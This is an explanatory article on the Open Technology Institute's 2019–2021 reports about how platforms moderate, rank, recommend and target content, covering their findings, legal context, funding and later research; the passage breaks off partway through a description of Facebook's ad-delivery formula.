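# The Open Technology Institute's reports on platform algorithms and accountability, 2019–2021

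## What are these reports, and who produced them?

The Open Technology Institute (OTI) is the technology policy programme of New America, a think tank in Washington. Between 2019 and 2021 it published a series of reports on how internet platforms such as Facebook, Google and YouTube use automated systems to decide what people see online. The reports cover four uses of these systems, which OTI together called content shaping: moderating posts, ranking them, recommending them, and targeting and delivering advertisements. Spandana Singh, a policy analyst at OTI, wrote most of the reports, aiming as much to change what companies and lawmakers did as to describe it. The reports predate platforms' use of large language models in moderation, so their descriptions of particular platforms are out of date.

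Sascha Meinrath founded the Open Technology Institute (OTI) in 2009 with a team made up mostly of technologists who helped communities build their own wireless networks, according to its anniversary report (Open Technology Institute, 2025). After 2014, under Alan Davidson and then Kevin Bankston, the staff moved from writing software to policy work and advocacy. Sarah Morris, a lawyer, became director in 2019, the year the series began. By then OTI had already been pressing companies to publish transparency reports, which give regular figures on government requests, content removals and similar actions. It had also helped write the Santa Clara Principles, a 2018 set of standards for content moderation. Singh's work reflects that history, with more disclosure nearly always among the first remedies.

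OTI also approached the subject as a free speech organisation. In a July 2020 Marketplace interview, *What would it take to moderate a platform as big as Facebook* (2020), Singh argued that moderation does not need one "gold standard" and that platforms should moderate in different ways because variety encourages free expression. The reports therefore treat wrongly removing a harmless post as a serious harm, as well as leaving a harmful one up.

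### The publications in order

The main series, *Holding Platforms Accountable: Online Speech in the Age of Algorithms*, consists of four studies and a summary. OTI launched the first study, *Everything in Moderation*, on July 22, 2019 with a blog post, New America's *Promoting Greater Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency Around Algorithmic Decision-Making in Content Moderation* (2019), in which it promised three more. *Everything in Moderation* covers automated moderation, with case studies of Facebook, Reddit and Tumblr. *Rising Through the Ranks* came out later in 2019. New America describes it as a study of how platforms use algorithms to rank and curate search results and news feeds.

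*Special Delivery* (Singh, 2020), published in February, covers advertising, using Google, Facebook and LinkedIn as case studies. *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Singh, 2020), published a month later, covers recommendations on YouTube, Amazon and Netflix. The summary, *Charting a Path Forward* (Singh, 2020), was published that September and combines themes from the four studies and from a series of public events OTI held on the same topics.

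Three more publications followed in 2021. The Coalition to Fight Digital Deception's *Trained for Deception* (2021), a joint effort by OTI, the Anti-Defamation League, Avaaz, Decode Democracy and Mozilla, applied much the same division of the subject to misinformation. In October, Singh and Doty's *Cracking Open the Black Box* (2021) surveyed ways of making algorithmic systems fair and accountable. It covered more than platforms, and New America's announcement of the launch event, also titled *Cracking Open the Black Box*, refers to "high-risk" AI in both private companies and government agencies. The third publication is a policy brief, *Regulating Platform Algorithms*.

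New America cited the October report in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, asking that developers of medium- and high-risk AI systems publish a basic explanation of each system and offer people an appeal. OTI had asked platforms to do something very similar when they take down posts.

### One post and one advertisement

Suppose that someone uploads a video to a large platform claiming that a herbal tea cures COVID-19.

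Content moderation, which comes first, means deciding whether a post breaks the platform's rules or the law, and removing, limiting or labelling it if so. A platform can do this before or after the video appears. Mozilla Foundation's *Content Moderation*, the web version of a chapter of *Trained for Deception*, explains that checks before publication work best for clearly defined categories, and that platforms use them less often for misleading claims, where context matters. So the tea video probably goes up. Another user or the platform's own software may flag it later. That software is typically a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether new content belongs to a category such as hate speech. A human moderator then reviews the flagged video, or the system removes it automatically.

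If the video stays up, ranking determines how many people notice it. The platform scores each item that could appear in a follower's feed, or in the results when somebody searches for "COVID cure", and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. A low score can keep people from seeing a video that breaks no rule.

A recommender system can also show the video to people who don't follow the uploader and haven't searched for anything. Someone who has watched several videos about herbal medicine might see it because it covers the same subject, or because people with a similar viewing history watched it. Singh calls the first approach content-based and the second collaborative filtering. Most real systems combine the two with other methods.

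Advertising works differently because somebody pays. An engineering firm advertising a job, for example, does the ad targeting. It chooses who is eligible to see the ad, such as adults within fifty miles who have shown an interest in engineering, often using categories that the platform's software suggests. The platform then handles ad delivery, which determines who actually sees the ad. Eligible people far outnumber the views the firm has paid for, and other advertisers want the same people's attention, so the platform runs an auction. The highest bid does not automatically win. On Facebook, according to the Coalition to Fight Digital Deception, a model also predicted each ad's "quality" from signals such as how many viewers had hidden it.

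The distinction between targeting and delivery matters for discrimination. The engineering firm can target men and women equally and still reach mostly men, because the delivery system has learned from past data that men are more likely to respond to such ads. A rule that covers only advertisers' choices would not address this.

### How OTI worked

In the advertising report's case studies, Singh gives a general and a technical overview for each company, then describes the controversies, the changes made since the 2016 presidential election, and the controls that users have.

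The reports rely on second-hand material, as OTI ran no experiments and had no internal company data. To describe YouTube's recommender, Singh used a 2016 paper by three Google researchers, YouTube's public statements, a Pew Research Center survey, and work by journalists and academics who had tried to reconstruct successive versions of the system. The moderation study relies heavily on a few earlier works. In New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, the chapter on what automated tools get wrong, eight of the eighteen notes cite *Mixed Messages?*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology. Singh also spoke to people in industry and civil society, and two specialists commented on the advertising report. They were Joe Westby of Amnesty International and Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that grades companies on human rights. Maréchal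 was not much of an outsider, since OTI's anniversary report lists that project's work among OTI's own achievements.

This kind of desk research is well suited to establishing what a company has made public. When Singh wrote that YouTube had never offered a comprehensive account of the main factors behind its recommendations, YouTube could have refuted the claim by pointing to one. The method also lets researchers compare companies, which is useful when each describes its systems in its own terms.

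It is much weaker on how often things go wrong. A section on "controversies" collects cases that reached a newspaper or a journal, and nobody can calculate an error rate from those. It is also weak on causes. Singh reported, for example, that recommendations had driven 70 percent of viewing time on YouTube since Google's AI division rebuilt the system around neural networks. Nobody could confirm that number without YouTube's own logs, and the passage doesn't give the share from before the rebuild, so a reader can't tell whether the new system increased the share.

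Similarly, the evidence for the most serious claims in the series, that ad delivery discriminates by race and sex and that recommenders promote extremist content, comes from other people's research, which Singh summarised but did not replicate. The credibility of these claims therefore depends on the original studies.

### The law behind the advice

OTI addressed most of its requests to companies, in large part because the First Amendment protects speech against the government and leaves Congress little room to tell a platform what it must carry or remove. Singh wrote that *Special Delivery* offers "only limited recommendations" to policymakers for this reason. In the September summary, Singh said lawmakers could still act, mainly by requiring transparency, making clear that existing laws against discrimination apply online, and passing a federal privacy law.

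When the series began, it was still fairly open whether a platform's choices about what to show count as speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech and the Regulation of Social Media Content* noted that few court decisions had addressed the question and that commentators were arguing by analogy from other kinds of case. OTI's caution now looks sound, because the Supreme Court went a long way towards an answer in 2024. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the majority treated the curation of a feed as protected expression, though it sent the cases back to the lower courts.

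Section 230, a provision of federal law, gives online services two kinds of immunity. *Something for Nothing*, a law review article, describes the first, which bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of what other people post. The second covers good-faith decisions to take material down. If a viewer of the tea video drinks the tea, avoids the hospital and falls gravely ill, the viewer generally cannot sue the platform as though it had made the video. If the platform removes the video, a lawsuit by the uploader over the removal will generally fail too.

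Defenders of the statute think moderation depends on it. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Section 230 removed legal incentives that discouraged platforms from moderating, and that weakening it would push them to remove lawful speech to be safe. *The United States’ Approach to “Platform” Regulation* (2025) lists the two protections among three main features of American law in this area. The third is the limits on what individual states may impose on the internet.

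One of the shield's gaps concerns the systems OTI studied. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* (2026) describes a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube after using them since childhood. Her complaint was about how the companies had designed their products, specifically infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Meta and Google were found negligent.

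### Who paid

Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of Craigslist's founder, funded the work, and Singh thanks it in both 2020 studies and the summary. New America as a whole also took money from companies that the series examines. *Special Delivery* has the fullest disclosure, naming Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, as funders of work at New America. It adds that LinkedIn's co-founder sat on the think tank's board and states that none of them "contributed funds directly to the research or writing of this report". *Why Am I Seeing This?* has a similar notice about Google, and the September summary also lists Apple as a donor.

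Donors to the wider institution, New America, help keep it running even when someone else pays for a particular report, and New America had already faced a public dispute over what such donors get in return. In August 2017 it dismissed Barry Lynn, a critic of monopolies whose team had praised a European antitrust fine on Google two months earlier. The Intercept (2017) put past donations from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, at $21 million. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), a colleague of Lynn's alleged that Schmidt had threatened to withdraw the funding. Google denied this. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017), New America's chief executive, called the implication that Google had lobbied for the split "absolutely false" and blamed the split on Lynn's refusal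 to follow standards of openness and collegiality.

Singh had no part in any of this, and the reports repeatedly criticize two of the donors, Google and Facebook, by name for secrecy and harmful results. The Open Technology Institute's *Year in Review* (2017) openly refers to the internet companies "we both collaborate and clash with".

If the reports are soft anywhere, it is probably in their treatment of the business model. In *Special Delivery*, Singh granted that ending targeted advertising would solve many of the problems in the report, but turned to milder measures because the model was likely to last for the time being. A group without advertising companies among its parent's donors might have pushed harder. But there were other reasons to hold back. By 2021 a campaign to ban "surveillance advertising" had the support of 42 organisations, but the Coalition to Fight Digital Deception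 observed that some grassroots and political groups stayed out of it because they depend on targeted ads to reach people.

### OTI since 2021

OTI has kept working on platforms, but more on who may use them and on what terms than on how they rank or recommend content. It helped update the Santa Clara Principles. As states began to require websites to check visitors' ages, OTI published an analysis of the technical options. Several briefs cited the analysis in a US Supreme Court case about a Texas law on adult sites. The Court upheld the law, and OTI responded that the decision put everyone's online privacy and security at risk. It has since proposed checking ages with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else about themselves. OTI has also argued for open AI models, and says that a federal study of July 2024 included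 its recommendations.

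## What did OTI find about automated content moderation, and does it still hold?

*Everything in Moderation* concluded that automated tools work well when a category has clear boundaries and plenty of known examples, and badly when the decision depends on interpreting what a post means. OTI wanted people to stay involved in moderation decisions. Most of this still holds in late 2026, but language models have made much of what OTI wrote about context outdated.

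### Matching and classifying

*Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, distinguishes between matching, where a platform looks for copies of files it has already banned, and classification, where it runs a classifier on new posts.

Matching starts with a file that somebody has already judged. Software turns the file into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and stores it in a database. When a user uploads something, the software compares its hash with the stored ones. Platforms generally use perceptual hashes, which record features such as the corners in an image or the frequencies in a recording, so that similar files get similar hashes and a cropped or watermarked copy still matches. A cryptographic hash, the type that software publishers use to show that a program hasn't been tampered with, would be useless for this because changing one pixel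 changes the whole string.

In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Over the next 24 hours users uploaded the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of them automatically. It also added hashes of about 800 altered versions to a database it shares with other companies.

A classifier scores posts that nobody has reviewed, based on patterns in its labelled examples, and the platform decides what to do at each score level. Facebook used its terrorism classifier to move high-scoring posts up the queue for specialist reviewers, and removed a few automatically when their scores were very high.

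Because a classifier generalises, it can go wrong in ways that matching can't. Perspective, a comment-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, once rated the single word "Arabs" 63 percent toxic and "I love führer" 3 percent. Matching can identify a particular song in a video, but it can't determine whether the video is a parody that copyright law allows.

Matching suits checks before publication because a person has already judged the original file. When a classifier makes a mistake, the consequences depend on whether it checks before or after publication. If a platform blocks a video about the herbal tea cure at upload, nobody else sees it, so only the uploader is likely to object. If the platform waits, other users can defend or report the video, but people will already have seen it. *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) treats prevention beforehand as a form of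 censorship, and punishment afterwards as censure of something a person has already said.

### Facebook, Reddit and Tumblr

OTI's three case studies cover companies that divide the work between people and software very differently.

Facebook writes one set of rules for the whole world and enforces them with classifiers and a large paid workforce. According to Facebook's *Understanding Social Media and Conflict* (2019), the company found 65.4 percent of the hate speech it removed in early 2019 before any user reported it, up from 51.5 percent two quarters earlier. The increase is evidence of faster detection, but the percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because it covers only posts that Facebook removed, rightly or wrongly, and leaves out hate speech the company missed.

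On Reddit, volunteers run each community and write many of its rules. In 2020, they removed nearly twice as much content as Reddit's own staff, according to *The Federalists of the Internet?*, a law review article. Many rely on AutoModerator, a program they configure themselves. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, studied it by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others. Its drawback, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), is that people still have to clean up after it. In New America's *Can democracy work on the internet?* (2021), OTI's policy director, Sharon Bradford Franklin, said local control lets niche communities flourish, including ones devoted to hatred and conspiracy theories.

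In December 2018, Tumblr banned most adult content and enforced the ban using automated detection alongside moderators and user reports. CNN (2019) found that Tumblr had wrongly flagged images of a woman breastfeeding, a fully clothed woman taking selfies and a vase. New York City's human rights commission opened an investigation that month. The Verge reported that the settlement required Tumblr to revise its appeals process, review thousands of old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its algorithms. It was one of the first times a regulator had got a social network to change its moderation over algorithmic bias.

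### Four limits

The first limit OTI identifies is that the tools' accuracy depends on how clearly people can define a category. Child sexual abuse material and copyrighted works have fairly settled boundaries and large collections of known examples, and New America's chapter on the tools' limits describes error rates low enough for wide use. Hate speech and extremism lack both advantages. Small platforms have a further problem because ready-made tools are less reliable than those that large companies train on their own users' posts. OTI probably overstated the tools' accuracy on copyright, though. Several studies that Gorwa and colleagues cite found that automated enforcement blocked a substantial amount of lawful material.

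Many of the errors in OTI's examples occurred because automated tools failed to account for context. An image tool could recognise a breast but probably couldn't tell pornography from breastfeeding, which many platforms allow. Twitter's search left out many posts tagged #gay and #bisexual, which the company blamed on an outdated algorithm that wrongly identified them as potentially offensive. People also change their language to get past filters, as white supremacists did by using "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. A human moderator can check the account behind a post to see what its author meant, but OTI warned that automating this check could make enforcement discriminatory.

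Bias enters through the data and through the people who label it. Developers can test whether their annotators agree, but that won't correct a prejudice that most of them share. Most language tools in 2019 handled English best. According to the Mozilla Foundation page, Facebook had moderators for about 50 languages and hate speech detection for about 30, on a service available in over 100. This gap between languages reinforces itself, because a company with fewer moderators in a language has fewer reliable examples for training, and its weaker classifier then sends moderators fewer of the posts they need to review.

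The last limit is opacity. Even developers struggle to explain how some models reach a result. Companies also withhold some of what they do know, citing trade secrets and the risk that people will game the filters. The legal scholars Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren doubted that looking inside the models would help, because it would yield a mass of data that few people could interpret. OTI took this objection seriously and suggested disclosing more about the training data as one alternative.

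### Why a high accuracy score can mislead

Researchers often define accuracy as how often a model makes the same decision as a person. OTI distrusted this measure because people have biases, and it wanted researchers to count wrongful flags and missed violations as well. Moderators also sometimes disagree, which leaves no single human decision for a model to match. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines Reddit cases in which different moderators took different actions on the same item.

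A high score can also hide many mistakes, even when everyone agrees on the rules. In a hypothetical example (not OTI's), 1 percent of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. A classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It classifies about 98 percent of all posts correctly, but 19,800 of the 28,800 posts it flags break no rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
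| Breaks the rules | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 97.9 percent of the posts correctly, but 19,800 of its 28,800 flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99 percent.

This happens because violations are rare. If only one post in a thousand broke the rules, about 96 percent of the flags would be wrong. The Alan Turing Institute's *written evidence (DAD0063)* to the UK Parliament estimated that abuse serious enough for mainstream platforms to remove makes up about 0.000001 percent of content. That looks far too low. Facebook removed 4 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2019, which at that rate would imply 400 trillion items on the site. But it is surely right that most posts are harmless.

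Something similar seems to have happened at Meta, Facebook's parent company. In a 2026 review, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen indicating that Meta's terrorism detection "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, since Meta can hardly have deleted 77 percent of all harmless posts in Arabic. That would be a little worse than in the invented example, where 69 percent of the flags were wrong.

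### People, deadlines and scale

OTI argued that software should "supplement, not supplant" people. In New America's launch post, OTI also asked companies to notify users whose posts they remove, offer a robust appeal, let researchers evaluate the models, and invest in models that can handle more varieties of speech. It urged governments not to press for rapid removal. A company facing a short deadline has good reason to delete whatever its classifier flags. Gorwa and colleagues made a similar point about Germany's NetzDG law and the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, which committed companies to removal within 24 hours. They argued that such short deadlines effectively required automation.

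In March 2020, companies sent moderators home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. According to the Mozilla Foundation page, platforms then removed more content, including legitimate news articles they flagged as spam, while conspiracy theories about the virus still got through. This fits OTI's argument, but the pandemic also changed what people were posting, so the switch to software may not fully explain the result.

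The strongest argument on the other side is scale. According to a paper on the website of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, traditional human-led moderation can no longer find and remove harmful content fast enough. NYU Stern reported that users and AI systems flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 50,000 hours, or 6,250 eight-hour shifts. A minute is optimistic for a long video or an unfamiliar dialect, but a company of Facebook's size could afford several times as many shifts. But searching a billion posts for violations by hand, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 350,000 shifts. So scale makes automation unavoidable for finding violations, but much less so for deciding what to do about them.

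EFF also accepts that there is a humane case for automation. Moderators look at horrific material, often for little pay, and software can spare them some of it. But EFF adds that the people who label the training data face much the same conditions.

Gorwa and colleagues point out that better software can't settle what counts as offensive or terrorist. Someone has to decide that before anyone can measure a classifier's errors, and the decision is easier to forget when the system runs smoothly. Facebook claimed to remove 99.6 percent of terrorist propaganda proactively, but its published removal figures covered only ISIS and Al-Qaeda, which avoided the harder question of which other groups count as terrorist. Its hate speech rules once protected racial groups but not sub-categories such as "black children", and even a flawless classifier would have enforced that distinction. EFF made a similar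 objection in *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, which criticised the filter but also argued that Tumblr hadn't needed the policy in the first place.

OTI's proposals only partly deal with this. An appeal can show that a platform misapplied its rule, but it usually won't get a bad rule changed. Researchers with access to the models could at least show which groups a rule affects most.

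### What has changed since 2019

The biggest technical change is the use of language models. With older classifiers, platforms needed labelled examples of each kind of violation. Platforms can now give a general model the written rule, the post and the surrounding conversation, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. They can change the policy by editing the instructions. These models can follow irony, quotation and coded language far better than the tools OTI examined, so OTI's claim that software cannot grasp nuance is out of date.

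Automated tools still can't always account for context, because the post may not contain the necessary information. For example, members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that others use against them, and a platform may not know whether the speaker belongs to that group. Using a model to predict this from the account's history brings back the risk of discrimination that OTI described.

Deployment also lags behind what the models can do. Reddit is developing Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule, whereas AutoModerator looks for keywords. ZURB, a design company, quotes one moderator who said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, and a Reddit vice-president who conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. This suggests that volunteers' rules are harder to automate than they look,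 though one community's experience isn't an error rate. Tumblr has also had trouble again. TechCrunch's *Tumblr’s content-filtering systems have been falsely flagging posts as ‘mature’* describes complaints about an experimental filter in Tumblr's Android app. Users blamed AI, and Tumblr promised improvements before a wider release.

In January 2025, Meta chose to automate less of its moderation. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. It said it would keep scanning for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, but would generally wait for somebody to report a post before acting on lesser ones. It also raised the confidence its systems needed before removing content, and said it had begun using language models for a second assessment in some cases.

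Checking flagged posts with a second model can help a lot, because violations are much more common among flagged posts than among all posts. If a model with the same error rates rechecked the 28,800 flags in the invented example, it would confirm 8,100 real violations and only 396 harmless posts, so about 5 percent of the remaining flags would be wrong. It would also miss 900 violations that the first model caught. This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic, since a post that one model misclassifies may well be misclassified by the other.

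Meta's change addresses OTI's worry about wrongful removals, but OTI had recommended doing so with more human judgment and better models. Waiting for user reports leaves more posts up and shifts some of the moderation work to users, including the targets of abuse, who may have to read the abuse before anyone acts.

Automated moderation still has much the same language bias that OTI described in 2019. EFF's review draws on studies by the Center for Democracy & Technology of four "low-resource" languages, which have relatively little data for training models. In 2025 the center reported inconsistencies, bias and errors in labelled datasets for languages and dialects including Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. It attributed these flaws to shifts in the languages and the small number of annotators who speak them. Language models can work in many more languages than Facebook's 2019 classifiers, but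 companies still need reliable examples from native speakers to find out how well the models work.

Opacity has eased the least of the problems OTI identified. A language model can write an explanation for each removal, which would be more useful than the notices many users got in 2019. But the explanation may not reflect what actually produced the decision, and outsiders still need access to test the system across many posts. EFF concluded in 2026 that many of the safeguards civil society groups had sought were still not fully in place. The first of its eight recommendations was that automation should help human moderators, not replace them.

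## What did OTI find about ranking, recommendation and advertising?

OTI's other three studies are about how a platform's software decides who sees the posts and ads it allows. Their best-supported finding is that Facebook could show a job ad mostly to men, or mostly to white people, when the advertiser had excluded nobody. The most disputed claim they cover is that engagement-driven recommendations, especially YouTube's, lead people towards extremism. There was little evidence for that in 2020, and later tests of recommendations and feeds have mostly found small effects or none.

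### Ranking and demotion

*Rising Through the Ranks* examines news feeds. These feeds start with what Meta's *Ranking and Content* calls inventory, which on Facebook is all the new posts, or posts with new activity, that a user could see on opening the app. The Integrity Institute is an association of people who work on platform safety, and its presentation *Trustworthy AI Ranked Feeds* says a feed's inventory can also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

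The score that determines each post's position usually combines several predictions. A platform may want people to keep coming back for months, but it can't easily predict which order of posts would achieve that. So it predicts simpler things, such as the chance that a user will like or comment on a post, and adds up the predictions with different weights. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 10. A post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment scores 0.30. A more provocative post, with chances of 5 and 4 percent, scores 0.45 and ranks first. If the platform cut the weight on comments to 2, the order would reverse.

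Demotion means lowering a post's position without removing it. Since 2016, Facebook has demoted posts that it considers harmful or low in quality but that don't break its rules, so a video about a herbal tea cure might well stay up but appear lower in people's feeds. Gillespie (2022) argued in *Do Not Recommend* that demotion is a form of content moderation and that platforms benefit from how little attention it gets.

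In September 2021 Facebook published a list of the kinds of posts it demotes, including clickbait and claims that fact-checkers had debunked. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) welcomed the list as the first of its kind from any platform, but complained that Facebook still hadn't defined "demote". A demoted post might go to the bottom of the inventory or only to the middle, where a user who kept scrolling would still see it. OTI also asked whether a debunked post would rank low if it was highly engaging. The question matters because if Facebook only halved a post's score, a sufficiently popular falsehood would still rank above most of the feed.

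Facebook also hadn't explained what it promotes, or which signals matter most. OTI didn't want a full list of the hundreds of thousands of signals, because it thought such a list might be useless. Facebook had published little evidence that demotion reduced the number of people who saw harmful posts. Its new report on widely viewed content was little help. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) pointed out that the rankings in the report's second edition counted each viewer once, no matter how many times that person had seen something.

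Outsiders have since tried to measure the effects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from 21 other pages, such as those of Walmart, the NFL and Netflix. If Facebook's treatment of news had no effect, reactions to the two groups should have risen and fallen roughly together. This is a reasonable test, though readers' growing boredom with news could produce the same result as a change in the algorithm.

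### Recommendations and watch time

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms have almost complete control over what they recommend, whereas in search, the user's search term limits what the results can be.

Content-based systems match an item's tags or text against a profile of the user's interests. Collaborative filtering can ignore content and instead compare people, or compare items by finding ones that the same people tend to buy or rate highly. It could therefore link the tea video to a vaccine conspiracy video without any information about either video's content, if enough people watch both.

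In *Why Am I Seeing This?*, Singh used YouTube as the main case. Until March 2012, YouTube's system recommended the videos people were most likely to click on. Video makers learned to attract clicks with sensational titles, and many viewers left soon after the video started. YouTube then gave more weight to watch time.

In an invented example (not Singh's), 10 percent of the people who see the first video's thumbnail click on it, and they watch for 1 minute on average. For the second video, 4 percent click, and they watch for 8 minutes on average. The old system ranks the first video higher because its click rate is higher. The new system ranks the second higher because its expected watch time per person shown the thumbnail is 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 minutes, compared with 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 minutes for the first.

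Within weeks of adopting the new metric, YouTube reported that views were falling and watch time was rising. Watch time then grew by 50 percent a year for three years. The metric probably contributed, but YouTube had also begun letting all video makers earn money from ads, which gave them another reason to make videos that people would finish.

Starting in 2015, Google's AI division rebuilt the system around two neural networks. The candidate network searches YouTube's whole library and uses collaborative filtering to pick a couple of hundred videos that might interest the user. The ranking network then scores those candidates, using more detail about each video and the user's history with it. The score is roughly the expected watch time from the example above. Splitting the work makes it feasible, since no company could run the detailed scoring on every video for every visitor. But a video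 that the candidate network misses won't be recommended, however high the ranking network would have scored it.

YouTube viewers got bored with recommendations that resembled what they had already watched, so Google's researchers added a system that tried to broaden their interests. The system raised views across the site by almost 1 percent. YouTube also began using likes, shares and satisfaction surveys to choose recommendations, and in January 2019 it began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The company said this change halved their watch time, but no independent researcher had checked the figure when Singh wrote.

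Amazon makes recommendations mostly by matching items with other items. This takes less computing than comparing customers, because the work needed for a live recommendation doesn't grow with the number of shoppers or products. Its recommendations can be harmful. In 2017 Channel 4 News found that Amazon suggested the other ingredients of black powder to shoppers looking at a common food chemical. Supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory also got a book into Amazon's top 75 by coordinating their purchases and reviews.

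Netflix makes its money from subscriptions rather than ads, so it needs to keep subscribers from cancelling. In 2018 some Black subscribers complained that it was choosing promotional images based on their race, for example by advertising *Love Actually* with a Black actor who has a minor role. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask members for their race and uses only their viewing history. Both claims could be true, because viewing history can be a proxy for race.

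Singh wanted platforms to explain each recommendation, let people choose which data to use, and ideally leave autoplay and recommendations off until a user turned them on. She didn't say what users would see instead. The obvious substitute is a list of the most popular items, but the QAnon book suggests that such lists are easy to manipulate.

### Do recommendations spread extremism?

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, was the best-known advocate of the argument that a system that rewards watch time will promote divisive and conspiratorial videos, because they hold people's attention. Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* describes a loop in which people engage with harmful posts, the platform predicts that they will do so again, and it shows them more such posts.

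The evidence Singh collected was suggestive at best. Researchers at the research institute Data & Society found that YouTube's recommendations grouped Fox News and Republican channels with the channels of conspiracy theorists such as Alex Jones, which were only a few clicks away. Mozilla published anecdotes from people who said the site had led them to unpleasant content. But a map of recommendations doesn't show how many people follow them, and people who saw nothing unusual had little reason to write to Mozilla.

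YouTube replied that advertisers dislike extremist videos and that, in its own tests, people who watched an extremist video then got more moderate recommendations on average. It released no data. Even if the average was right, a minority of viewers could still have got steadily more extreme recommendations.

Singh also reported a different explanation from the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips. They argued that YouTube made it easy to produce radical videos for an audience that already wanted them, and that politicians and journalists blamed the algorithm because that suggested an easy fix. Becca Lewis of Data & Society put more weight on search and on the relationships between video makers and their audiences.

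Later research has supported the sceptics' view. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended those channels to anyone else. But the study took place after the 2019 changes, so it can't rule out that the earlier system was worse.

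Singh also raised the worry that personalisation traps people in "filter bubbles" of views they agree with. For *More of the Same*, 1,598 people from across the US searched for news topics on Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and they all got very similar top results.

Experiments on feeds can test cause and effect more directly. Around the 2020 election, Meta and a group of academics gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

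A field experiment published in 2026 tested a larger range of alternatives during the 2024 presidential election. Researchers recruited 9,386 people and used a browser extension to give each of them either the normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations on average. When people rated each party from 0 to 100, the gap between their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly more bad experiences on social media.

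The effect on hostility is real but tiny. A platform might achieve a larger one, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people also use their phones. Time spent on the platforms also changed very little. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, which weakens the claim that platforms can't afford to rank differently.

These results count against the idea that ranking is a main cause of polarisation. They are much weaker evidence about extremism, because an average over thousands of people could easily miss harm to a few dozen. Engagement-based ranking may still give some harmful posts a bigger audience, but nobody has shown that it radicalises many people.

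### How tracking feeds targeting

In *Special Delivery*, Singh first describes how companies collect data about people. A third-party cookie lets one company follow a browser across every site that carries its code. Phones reveal where people live, work and shop. Deleting cookies doesn't fully prevent tracking, because a browser's version, language, plug-ins and other settings can identify it. In a 2015 Electronic Frontier Foundation study that Singh cites, 84 percent of participants had a unique combination of these settings. Data brokers add shopping and census records, and can guess someone's ethnicity from a name and a postcode.

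Facebook let advertisers pick people by age, location or interest, or upload a list of customers for Facebook to find. They could also ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resembled those on the list. Independent tests found that a lookalike audience could reproduce the racial make-up of the original list, even though nobody had specified race.

Some of the targeting was discriminatory. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica bought home-rental ads on Facebook that excluded African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps from seeing them. Large employers had also limited job ads to younger people. Singh wanted platforms to ban targeting by protected traits and known proxies for them, such as neighbourhood, and to have people review housing, job and credit ads before they ran. LinkedIn only asked advertisers to certify that they wouldn't discriminate, and Singh pointed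 out that they could lie.

### The ad-delivery experiment

Banning those options would still leave the platform's own choice of who sees an ad. According to Singh, Facebook awarded each ad slot to the ad with the highest total value:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + user value

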